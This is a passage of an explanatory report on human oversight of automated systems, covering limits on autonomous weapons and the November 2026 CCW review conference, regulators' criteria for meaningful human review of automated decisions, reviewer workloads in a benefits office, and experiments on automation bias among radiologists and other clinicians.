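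Limits on time, place and scale work partly by reducing the number of chances to make a mistake. Suppose a weapon searches a road for rocket launchers, and its software mistakes one civilian lorry in 1,000 for a launcher. If 200 civilian lorries use the road every hour, the expected number of mistakes in a one-hour mission is:

200 × 1/1,000 = 0.2

Over 24 hours, the software can be expected to mistake 4.8 civilian lorries for launchers, or 9.6 if the weapon also searches a second road with the same traffic. The software is no less accurate than before, but the commander has let it examine 48 times as many lorries as it would in one hour on one road. If only two real launchers use the first road that day, most of the vehicles the software selects there will be civilian. A limit of two strikes would cap the damage at two lorries, even if the software were much less accurate than its makers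 thought.

Deactivation is the least dependable limit on these weapons where armies most want to use them. The *War on the Rocks* article argues that the US military needs autonomy because it may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. An operator who can't communicate with a weapon can't switch it off, so a timer that ends the attack automatically is safer than a stop button alone.

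Government experts have included some of these limits in a draft under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. According to the ICRC, their July 2026 draft would ban using an autonomous weapon if its effects could not be anticipated and limited as the law requires. It would also require human judgement and control, and testing in realistic and varied conditions.

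Unlike earlier versions, the draft did not restrict targets to objects that are military by nature. It also lacked the ban that the ICRC most wants, on autonomous weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact" of people. That wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning those mines. A ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to verify than the mine ban, because a software update might be enough to turn a weapon that targets vehicles into one that targets people.

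### Control or judgement

Many governments and campaign groups want a treaty that requires "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons. The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment." A Department of Defense directive requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise such judgment over the use of force.

A person can exercise judgement at a desk the day before an attack, whereas "control" suggests that she can still affect what happens. The word "appropriate" is also deliberately flexible. The US government explained in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks that no single level of human judgement suits every situation.

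Suppose a navy sends a weapon out of radio range for six hours to sink one class of warship. If the commander has studied the area and the test results, she could meet the American standard. The weapon would fail a standard of direct, real-time control, which is what Eggert means by "control". It might still pass Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tests if it responded to the right reasons and someone understood it and accepted the blame. How much the two phrases differ therefore depends on which definition of control a treaty adopts.

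The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon, as the *War on the Rocks* article stresses. It relies on rigorous testing and review by senior officials. According to the Department of Defense's summary, everyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must also use "appropriate care". These requirements are serious, but the department wrote them and can relax them.

According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the department first issued the directive in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered another update within 90 days and a review every year. That deadline fell around the start of September, so a newer version may have replaced the 2023 one.

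American practice may be moving towards less human control. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a revision of the military's targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine describes a future move from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This doesn't strictly contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing what the military does now, not what it may do later. But the directive does not require a human in the loop, so the official's assurance depends on current policy.

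Congress may not settle the matter either. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Senate defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but does not specify what that would look like. Allies use similar language, and a government can agree with both camps by combining their phrases. The Cove, an Australian Army site, quotes a British policy of "appropriate human oversight" alongside wider British guidance that promises "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement".

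### The Review Conference of November 2026

The countries in the CCW hold a review conference every five years, and the seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Before it opened, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on binding rules, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report published by WFTV. Campaigners wanted the negotiations to take one year (Human Rights Watch, 2026). About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

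The CCW's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Russia first objected to the presence of observers, especially the European Union, according to *Países abrem caminho para acordo global sobre a regulamentação de armas autônomas*, from the Brazilian outlet Jovem Pan. Disputes over procedure then led to the cancellation of some formal meetings. Some countries rejected the word "negotiate", so the others settled for "elaborate". The talks ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

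The agreement gives the government experts another two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an international instrument on autonomous weapons. A News reports that they had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the conference. In 2028 they are to recommend what legal form it should take, including whether it should become a binding protocol to the convention, but the countries that refused to promise a treaty in 2026 can refuse again then.

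Some opposing governments consider the existing law of war adequate. At the previous review conference, in 2021, the American delegation said that a non-binding text would help clarify what international law requires and would promote responsible behaviour, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. The magazine attributed Russia's opposition to a wish not to restrict itself in advance. The new American targeting doctrine also openly gives a military reason, which is that the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

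Governments could agree on a non-binding text sooner and revise it as the technology changes, but it would offer little protection against a government that changed its mind during a war. The argument from existing law is weaker, because the two sides disagree about what that law requires of a commander who doesn't know which target the weapon will strike. If they agreed on that, the opponents of a treaty would give up much less by accepting one.

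The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity, according to A News. It wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrict the rest. ICRC official Cordula Droege asked for "red lines that should never be crossed", according to The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, was more hopeful, saying the path to a binding instrument was "still open".

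Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate one outside the CCW. In a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto, 163 states backed a call for negotiations in October 2026. Countries that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines went outside the CCW in the 1990s and then put pressure on the others, an approach Stern considers largely successful. A treaty made this way would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined, and they are among the countries most likely to build the weapons.

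Even a binding CCW protocol might do little to restrict armed police robots. The convention covers armed conflict and expressly excludes riots and other internal disturbances. Unless states gave the protocol a wider scope, preventing an autonomous version of the Dallas robot would still depend on human rights law and each country's own rules on police force.

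## Giving the reviewer a real power to decide

A rule that a human must approve every suspension protects nobody if that human can't say no in practice. Suppose the benefits office tells its reviewer that she decides each flagged case, and gives her a button marked "cancel". But she has 500 cases a month, sees a score but no documents, and has a manager who wants a written explanation whenever she disagrees with the software. She will probably confirm most of the suspensions.

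Data protection authorities have published lists of what a reviewer needs. They agree on authority, information and competence, but differ on time, protection from penalties and whether she has to look at every case.

### What three regulators ask for

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law in the UK. Its draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (31 March 2026) lists five criteria for human involvement in automated decision-making (ADM). The human should review the decision while she can still affect it. She should be able to influence the outcome, have the discretion and authority to alter it, and have enough training to understand the system's logic and limits. She should also take into account the data and factors behind the decision. She has to do this every time, and the organisation should keep a record of how she was involved. Designing the system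 or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement.

The ICO closed its consultation on *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) on 29 May and still listed the text as a draft in June, so anyone relying on the wording should check for a final version. The ICO says the guidance will also inform a statutory code of practice.

*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a March consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, goes into more detail. The final version, published that July, still covers workload and genuine authority to override, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). The Dutch regulator uses "intervention" for what the ICO calls "involvement". In the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?*, "intervention" means only the review that a person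 can request after a solely automated decision.

The EDPS borrows four conditions from a 2024 study by Sterz and co-authors. The reviewer needs a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, the agency to override the system, and "fitting intentions", meaning she tries to prevent harm to the people affected.

| What the reviewer needs | ICO draft | Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens draft | EDPS paper |
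|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the outcome | Yes | Yes, in practice as well as on paper | Yes |
| Time | Not listed | Yes, but no fixed amount | Yes, depending on the decision |
| Information | The data and factors behind the decision | Also relevant facts the algorithm never had | Enough to understand and evaluate the decision |
| Competence | Training and qualifications | Skill in the decision itself and an understanding of the algorithm | Expertise in the field, and training that includes past failures |
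| No penalty for disagreeing | Not listed | Yes | Yes |

The ICO describes its criteria as non-exhaustive, so an inspector could still ask about time and penalties, but an office working down the list might miss them. The omission is odd because the ICO once wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the software, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The final guidance should restore that point and also cover time.

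Two similar examples show how the British and Dutch standards differ on what information a reviewer needs. The ICO accepts as meaningful involvement a human resources manager warning an employee about lateness after reviewing data from the automated clocking-in system. In the Dutch example, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker who clocked in late, and the reviewer notices that he had a dentist's appointment. The Dutch standard is better because a manager who only rereads the clock data will nearly always confirm that the employee was late. However, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens adds that asking people for more information can burden them, and that privacy law limits what a reviewer may collect.

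The EDPS accepts that an office with a very large number of decisions may check only a sample of them, though it warns that sampling comes too late for the people already harmed and offers little to those outside the sample. The ICO says that ad hoc spot checks are not sufficient. The two positions are compatible, because an office can use a sample to learn how well its software works but can't claim that a person made the decisions nobody looked at.

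One passage in the ICO's draft could weaken the rest. The ICO doesn't count software as making a decision when it applies a simple rule that a human set in advance, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. A manager who uses software to suspend payments to everyone who has changed address twice in a year could argue that she made the decision herself when she wrote the rule. A claimant could reply that stopping someone's income requires a judgement about that person, while refusing a type of card does not. The claimant would have the better case, but the ICO should settle the point in the draft.

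### What a reviewer has to know

A competent reviewer in the benefits office needs to know benefits law and how the software behaves. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests asking whether she could make the decision without the algorithm, and whether she knows how often it makes mistakes. The second question matters a lot here because a reviewer who has heard only that the software is 96 per cent accurate will expect fraud in every flagged file, although seven in ten flags are wrong.

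Examples are more useful than general warnings. The EDPS recommends training reviewers on cases in which the system failed, and cites research suggesting that this reduces automation bias. The office could show the reviewer the cases of ten honest claimants whose employers sent their payroll records late, so that she knows what to look for and where to check it.

Some decisions require more skills than one person can have. A doctor may be able to judge a scan but not the software that marked it. For such cases, the Dutch authority suggests a team in which those who decide about the person work with colleagues who understand the algorithm. This makes sense in a hospital, but in a small office it could create the gap between supplier and manager that fails Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing test, unless one team member understands both the decision and the algorithm well enough to answer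 for the result.

### How many reviewers the office needs

Time is the easiest condition to check, because it only takes arithmetic. Suppose a proper review takes 45 minutes. The reviewer spends 15 minutes reading the file, 10 checking the employer's records, 15 on the phone to the claimant and 5 writing down her reasons. The monthly workload is then:

500 × 45 minutes = 22,500 minutes = 375 hours

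After leave, meetings and training, a reviewer has about 120 hours a month for cases. The cases take 375 hours a month, so the office needs at least four reviewers, because three would leave 20 cases undecided every month. With four, the office would have 105 spare hours a month, which it will need when someone is ill.

With only one reviewer, each case gets:

120 × 60 minutes ÷ 500 = 14.4 minutes

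The reviewer can't finish reading the file in the time she has, and nobody phones the claimant. If the office hired her to give claimants a hearing, it has failed, however good her judgement is.

The 45-minute figure is invented. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says there is no ideal amount of time, because it depends on the decision, and advises organisations to measure how long reviewers need while they are still testing the process. It is best to do this before the office sets any targets, because timing reviewers who are already rushing would not show how long they need.

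An office that can't afford four reviewers can reduce the number of flags. One reviewer can handle 160 cases a month at 45 minutes each. The better algorithm described earlier produces that many flags, so buying it would save three salaries and spare honest claimants. If the office has to keep the old algorithm, it could act only on the 160 strongest flags and accept that it will miss some fraud.

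The EDPS recommends the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks a critical decision. The second reader can review the first one's conclusion, or the two can decide without seeing each other's answers, so that the second doesn't simply follow the first. Having two people review every flag would take 750 hours a month, which would require seven reviewers. But a second full review of only the 50 hardest cases would take 37.5 hours, which would fit in the time the four reviewers have to spare.

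### A gate or a switch

The reviewer's place in the process also affects how much she can achieve. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) calls a human in the loop "constitutive" because the process can't produce an effective decision without her. It calls a human on the loop "corrective" because she can only prevent or change decisions that would otherwise go ahead. If no letter can go out without a person's signature, her role is constitutive even if she never reads the letters.

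A gate suits decisions that are few, serious and slow, while a switch suits numerous or fast ones if a mistake does limited damage before someone corrects it. The choice depends on the individual decision, so one system can use both. In one of Baum and Laux's examples, a car waits for the driver to confirm each lane change but picks its own route unless she overrules it. It also brakes in emergencies, too quickly for her to step in, but she may be able to adjust the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand, which Baum and Laux call "anticipatory" control.

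| Decision in the benefits office | Number and speed | Harm if wrong | Suitable position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a whole payment | Up to 500 a month, and each can wait | Grave | In the loop |
| Withholding a tenth of a payment | Up to 500 a month, and each can wait | Small, and the office can repay it | On the loop, with a week to cancel |
| Approving a routine claim | Thousands a month | Small for the claimant | Limits set in advance, with regular checks |

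Full suspensions only partly fit the rule, because they are serious and slow but not few. The office must either pay for enough reviewers or make fewer suspensions. Instead, managers often keep the review requirement, hire one reviewer and tell her to clear the queue.

In that situation a switch may protect people better. Suppose the reviewer has to sign or cancel all 500 flags, and at 14 minutes each she recognises only one honest claimant in ten, which saves 35 people from suspension. Now suppose that suspensions go ahead unless she cancels them, and she spends her 120 hours on 160 files chosen at random, at 45 minutes each. About 112 belong to honest claimants. If the extra time lets her judge four in five of these correctly, she saves about 90 people.

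| One reviewer with 120 hours | Honest claimants suspended | What happens to the other files |
|---|---|---|
| Must sign or cancel all 500 | 315 | There are none, but she rushes every file |
| Can cancel any, reads 160 properly | 260 | 340 suspensions go ahead unread |
| Must decide each case, may let the rest wait | 22 | 340 claimants keep being paid |

The comparison depends on how much rushing harms her judgement. If she could still recognise more than about one honest claimant in four at 14 minutes a file, signing everything would protect more people. The switch also leaves 238 honest claimants suspended without anyone opening their files, and the law treats those suspensions as solely automated.

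The last arrangement protects honest claimants far better than the others, but it leaves about 102 fraudulent claimants in the queue, still being paid, and the queue grows by 340 cases a month. A manager will soon want to clear it, and the way to do that without weakening the reviews is to hire more reviewers.

Someone on the loop can also correct more than individual cases. Her possible targets, according to Baum and Laux, include the software, the tools of the person in the loop, that person herself and the organisation around them. If a fault in the payroll records flags 2,000 honest claimants in one night, a reviewer in the loop sees a long series of plausible files, but a supervisor who watches the daily totals sees that something is wrong and can hold the whole batch. Large offices should probably have both, and they should be different people. Baum and Laux treat one person in both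 roles as a design problem. A benefits reviewer who supervised her own work, for example, would have to notice the mistakes she had just missed.

### How reviewers lose their power

The most familiar failure is that reviewers sign decisions without reading the files. An office can detect this if it keeps the right records. Its log may show that a reviewer opened a file for eight seconds, confirmed 90 cases on the afternoon before payment day, or pasted the same sentence into every box marked "reasons". The ICO wants a record of how the human was involved, but a ticked box confirming "human review completed" looks the same whether or not the reviewer read the file. A useful record lists the documents the reviewer opened and the fact that decided the case.

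A low override rate is weaker evidence, since reviewers also agree with the software more often when it improves. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens treats the rate as a starting point for investigation. It also warns that monitoring can discourage reviewers from questioning the algorithm openly, so the office should explain why it keeps these records and how it will use them.

Sometimes reviewers read the file, see the mistake and sign anyway. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category but rarely did. Their handbook said the system would record any change, and according to a study that Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites, one trainer warned them not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it". The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or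 prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above, and that the advisers were overworked and poorly trained. Any one of these would have been enough to keep overrides rare, so nobody can tell from the low number alone how many people the algorithm put in the wrong category.

Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and often sent them debt notices when the figures differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. The EDPS reports that many processed them without a proper review, influenced by targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. Such targets can deter staff from overriding the system even when they are allowed to. If confirming a notice takes a minute and cancelling one takes an hour, an employee who cancels ten spends more than a working day on them and falls behind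 on the target.

An office can check whether reviewers are being discouraged from overriding the software by comparing how much work each choice takes. If a reviewer must write a paragraph to override the software but can confirm its decision with one click, the process discourages her from disagreeing. Both choices should require reasons of similar length. If overrides suddenly fall after a manager's email, or come only from staff with permanent contracts, that is another sign that reviewers are being discouraged.

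Removing the targets may not be enough. A study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, described by the EDPS, ran experiments on hiring and lending with 1,400 professionals. Some received recommendations from software designed to reduce bias, and others from software without that feature. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and employees tended to put the company's interests first even when nobody had stated them. A reviewer whose office constantly talks about fraud may need someone to tell her that clearing an honest claimant is also part of the job.

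Missing case files are harder for an outsider to spot, because even a conscientious reviewer may have nothing to review. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of a payment that looks suspiciously large because someone misplaced a comma. A reviewer would see the error at once in the original document, but not in a risk score. In another of its examples, the address field is empty because the claimant's address is protected. The software may flag the gap as concealment, though the claimant could be hiding from a violent partner. If the reviewers' written reasons mention only the score, and no reviewer has phoned a claimant in months, they probably don't have the files.

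The order in which reviewers see information matters too. Someone who first sees a red label reading "potential fraudster" may interpret every later document with that suspicion in mind. Baum and Laux distinguish between people who form their judgement independently of a system and people who form it through the system. The office can encourage independent judgement by showing the documents first and asking for a provisional answer before showing the score. The Dutch authority also proposes mixing in some cases that the algorithm did not flag, so the reviewer can't assume that every file is suspicious.

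### Dividing the work by stereotype

Having software do the calculations and people handle the exceptions can fail in a subtler way. The American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They warn, in a passage that the EDPS quotes, that a hybrid system can "foster the worst of both worlds". People may slow the software down, their biases may make its results less consistent, and the software's speed and rigidity may stop them from making a considered decision.

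The EDPS applies the idea to the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing assumed that an automatic system, MCAS, could handle the structured task of adjusting the stabiliser while pilots dealt with anything unusual. MCAS sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly, and pilots with little information and inadequate training struggled to override it. Two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. Better training might have helped even if the tasks had been divided the same way, so the case is stronger evidence about preparing people to take over than about how to divide tasks between people and machines.

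The warning is compatible with the view of Zerilli and colleagues, who would give software a task only if it is clearly better at that task. But it would be a mistake to assume that software is better at a task because the task involves numbers. Suppose the benefits office lets the software compare incomes and asks the reviewer to consider only hardship. The reviewer assumes that the income figures are right because the software handles them. When an employer's records arrive six weeks late, she may sympathise with the claimant but still suspend the claimant's benefits over income that the claimant has already declared.

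The office can check whether this is happening by sorting its overrides by reason. If reviewers often cite illness or family trouble but never a wrong income figure, either the figures are all correct or reviewers aren't checking them. The office could find out which by phoning a few employers.

### The moral crumple zone

An investigator looking for whoever approved a wrongful suspension will find the reviewer's name. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator with little control over a machine absorbs the blame, which protects the machine's reputation and the organisation behind it.

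The EDPS points out that the phrase "pilot error" often hides poor training, flawed procedures or badly designed controls. It recommends asking why a system allowed so many unanswered alerts to build up, as well as why one controller missed one of them.

Operators are not always powerless, however. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone. She could have been watching the road, and it is fair to blame her for not doing so. But the National Transportation Safety Board also criticised Uber for not adequately ensuring, in its design, that the driver was supervising the car. If Uber had only replaced the driver, the next one would have had the same dull job and would probably have been tempted by the same distractions.

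Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says an organisation should not punish reviewers for making a mistake, but should still check the quality of their work, and that incorrect decisions may have consequences. This leaves managers a good deal of discretion. A reviewer who had 45 minutes and never opened the file should answer for that, while one who read it carefully and misjudged a difficult case may only need more training. If the reviewer had only 14 minutes, whoever decided on the staffing should answer for the mistake.

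The office can prepare for that question by having a manager sign the staffing sum each month. It could also give the reviewer a third button, marked "not reviewed", which sends the case back to the queue while the claimant is still paid. Without this button, a reviewer who runs out of time has to record a decision she didn't make.

### Employers who thought a person was deciding

Organisations can make decisions without human involvement and not know it. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 about their use of automated recruitment tools, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean for AI*. Most believed the tools only supported human decisions. The evidence showed that these employers were making solely automated decisions, according to DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026).

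The ICO itself is more careful in *Recruitment rewired*, saying that many employers with automated recruitment are "likely relying on solely automated decisions as part of this process". Thirty employers are too few to give a national figure. Still, the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, so the problem may not be confined to recruitment.

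An employer could easily make this mistake in good faith. Suppose 400 people apply for a job, the software rejects 360, and a recruiter carefully reads the remaining 40 applications. She chooses whom to interview and hire, and would truthfully say that she makes the decisions. But nobody read the other 360 applications, so nine in ten applicants received a solely automated decision.

The recruiter is also badly placed to discover the software's mistakes, because she sees only the applicants it let through. The benefits reviewer, by contrast, receives the files of honest claimants whom the algorithm wrongly flagged. If the recruiter's software rejected a good candidate for taking two years off to look after her father, the recruiter never sees that application, and the 40 she does see may look excellent.

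The ICO's *Key findings how are employers automating their recruitment processes* tells employers to assess their level of human involvement more thoroughly. DLA Piper advises employers to treat the report as a strong signal that enforcement may follow. Employers could start with the rejected applicants, since they are the ones who lost out, and ask who decided each outcome and what that person read. Reading the other 360 applications at five minutes each would take 30 hours, and the employer presumably bought the software to avoid that work.

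## Testing whether reviewers catch the algorithm's errors

A reviewer may have the authority, time and files she needs and still miss most of the algorithm's mistakes. To find out how many she catches, someone has to test her on cases with known mistakes. Researchers have done this mainly with doctors, and the results vary widely between tasks.

### Green's review of 41 policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty of them restrict decisions that software makes alone, as the GDPR does. Fourteen require that officials keep the discretion to depart from the software's decisions, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

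Green concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies do harm by lending legitimacy to flawed tools. An agency can defend a poor algorithm by pointing to the official who supervises it.

Some reviewers accept an algorithm's bad advice. Police in London judged matches from a live face recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Other reviewers use poor judgment when they reject advice. In several parts of the United States, judges often detained defendants whom software had recommended releasing before trial. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

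It is hard to say how many of those detentions were mistakes, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The racial difference is easier to see, although a judge may know things about a defendant that the score leaves out. Still, lawmakers can't assume that officials will use the power to override an algorithm well just because they have it.

Green's example of false reassurance is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court on COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court worried about the tool's errors and biases, but let judges use it in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to show judges a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to, the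 court needed to ask whether the score was good enough.

His claim about what people can't do is empirical, and some of his own evidence counts against it. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff overrode many of the errors made by a tool that helps them decide which families to investigate.

### Radiologists and a simulated AI

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, May 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The radiologists assigned each image a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. They saw suggestions supposedly from an AI system, which the researchers had simulated. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

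| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct over all 40 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Someone who copied all 40 suggestions without looking at an image would have scored 70 per cent. On these figures, only the very experienced radiologists matched that score. They followed enough wrong suggestions, and rejected enough right ones, to lose most of the benefit of their training.

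The comparison with copying depends on the error rate, which the researchers chose. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls the experiment's internal logic strong but warns against applying its figures directly to practice, because the radiologists were responding to a pretend system. The figures also don't show how the radiologists would have rated the same images without a suggestion.

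### Missed cancers and false alarms

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison using a commercial product. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again with it six weeks later. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the software missed and 14 healthy cases that it wrongly marked as suspicious.

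Without the software, the median reader found 71 per cent of those 14 cancers, or about ten. With the software, the figure fell to 39 per cent, or between five and six. The software had given no warning about these cancers, and the readers apparently took that as a sign that the image was clear.

The false alarms had the opposite effect. Readers correctly passed 39 per cent of the healthy cases that the software had marked, compared with 21 per cent when they worked alone. One possible reason is that each mark came with a score out of 100, and a low score may have reassured a doctor who already suspected something. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, which covers the full paper of July 2026, describes a normal mammogram on which the software displayed scores of 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without the software, and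 two did so with it.

This was a pilot study, and the researchers ask for caution. All the readers used the AI in the second round, so the order of the rounds could explain part of the change, although remembering the cases should have helped them find more cancers. The test set also contained far more software errors than a clinic would normally see.

Experience may protect people better against false alarms than against missing warnings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine doctors read 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced doctors gave a rating of unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced doctors gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. Thirty readings per group is a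 small sample, but the pattern fits the experienced NHS readers, who dismissed false marks and missed unmarked cancers.

Most of the software errors that a benefits reviewer sees are false alarms if she reviews only flagged claims. But the software can also fail to highlight relevant information in a flagged file. If it highlights a gap between declared income and payroll records but not the employer's letter explaining the gap, she may skim past the letter.

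### A case where the combination worked

In a Chinese laboratory study published in October 2023, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for torn ligaments in 200 knee scans, once with software and once without. The researchers randomised which came first and left 14 days between the rounds. The clinicians averaged 87.2 per cent accuracy on their own and 96.4 per cent with the software. Based on the published breakdown, the software alone was right in about 90.9 per cent of readings, so clinicians using the software were more accurate on average than either was alone.

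In 833 of the 8,000 readings, clinicians corrected a wrong answer after seeing the software's correct one. In 132, they changed a correct answer to match the software's wrong one. The software reduced errors overall, but this automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the mistakes that remained.

The average also doesn't show how the clinicians did when the software was wrong, which happened in about 9 per cent of readings. With the software, they were still right in about 67 per cent of those cases, which is respectable, but they were right in about 77 per cent when they worked alone.

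When the researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterwards, all of them denied that the AI had misled them. An office will therefore probably learn very little by surveying its reviewers about automation bias.

Before the test, the researchers told the clinicians how accurate the software was at each level of confidence and showed them examples of right and wrong diagnoses. This preparation may explain the good result, but every clinician received it, so there is no unprepared group for comparison. The gains were also uneven, with orthopaedic doctors who had no sports medicine training going from 79.0 to 95.5 per cent and the specialists from 96.5 to 98.2 per cent.

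Iversen (2025), in *AI system found to boost mammo lesion detection without increasing reading time*, reports another favourable result from a Dutch-led team that July. Twelve radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and found more cancers with AI support without spending more time. Like the knee study, this one measured how people did overall with software that was usually right, whereas Taib and colleagues concentrated on cases where the software was wrong. An office needs to know both kinds of result, since both can be true of the same product.

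### The average over many experiments

To judge whether successes like the knee study are typical, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled more than 100 experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, the survey that Wilson and colleagues cite. On average, people and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

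Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results. A g of −0.23 is a modest loss. If the results follow a bell curve, it puts the average combination at about the 41st percentile of what the better of the two achieves alone.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis from October that updates itself as new experiments appear, estimates the loss at −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18. This suggests that the newer experiments haven't overturned the earlier finding. The two intervals overlap a good deal, so the result doesn't show that combinations are getting worse.

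Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone where the AI was better than the people. The knee study is an exception, because the average clinician was less accurate than the software, but the two together were more accurate than either alone. The benefits office can't infer from a pooled average how well its own reviewers will do. They may be as good as the knee specialists or as suggestible as the inexperienced radiologists, and the office has to test them to find out.

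### Remedies

Designers often propose having software explain its output so that a reviewer can see when the reasoning is bad. A study published in *JAMA* in December 2023 tested this. Miliard, in *JAMA research*, describes it as a randomised survey in which hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from more than a dozen states judged written cases. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, systematically biased software lowered their accuracy by over 11 percentage points. When such software also gave explanations, the loss was still about nine points.

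Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust the algorithm's recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong. Training helps somewhat, but in the research he reviews, automation bias persists after training and after explicit instructions to verify the output.

Having reviewers record a provisional answer before they see the score is more promising. Green cites experiments from 2019 and 2021 in which this kind of prompt improved the combined result. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* recommends it for mammography, with doctors first reading the images unaided and writing down what they think. Recommendations are more common than tests, though. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, which maps what existing reviews propose, found that they mostly offered remedies as advice or design principles and did not pool evidence on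 whether these work.

Even if recording a judgement first didn't improve decisions, it would give the office the reviewer's answer on each file from before and after she saw the score. Once the office knew the truth about the claims, it could count, as the knee researchers did, how often she changed a wrong answer to a right one after seeing the score and how often she changed a right answer to a wrong one.

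The knee researchers proposed hiding the software's diagnosis whenever its output fell in a range where it misled clinicians more often than it corrected them. They estimated that this would cut automation bias by 41.7 per cent. But they based the estimate on the same readings they had used to find the range, and assumed that clinicians who saw no diagnosis would answer as they had in the unaided round. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a simulation of the same idea, suggests that hiding predictions helps when the human is the better judge, and that showing every prediction is better when the software is more accurate.

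There is less evidence from office work than from hospitals. In *Check the box!*, a study of software that preselects job applicants, the quality of decisions depended on how intensively people verified the output. Early evidence from the study suggests that both the organisation and the design of the tool influence how intensively people verify. A new screen layout alone may therefore not help a reviewer whose manager rewards speed.

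### Making the agency prove it first

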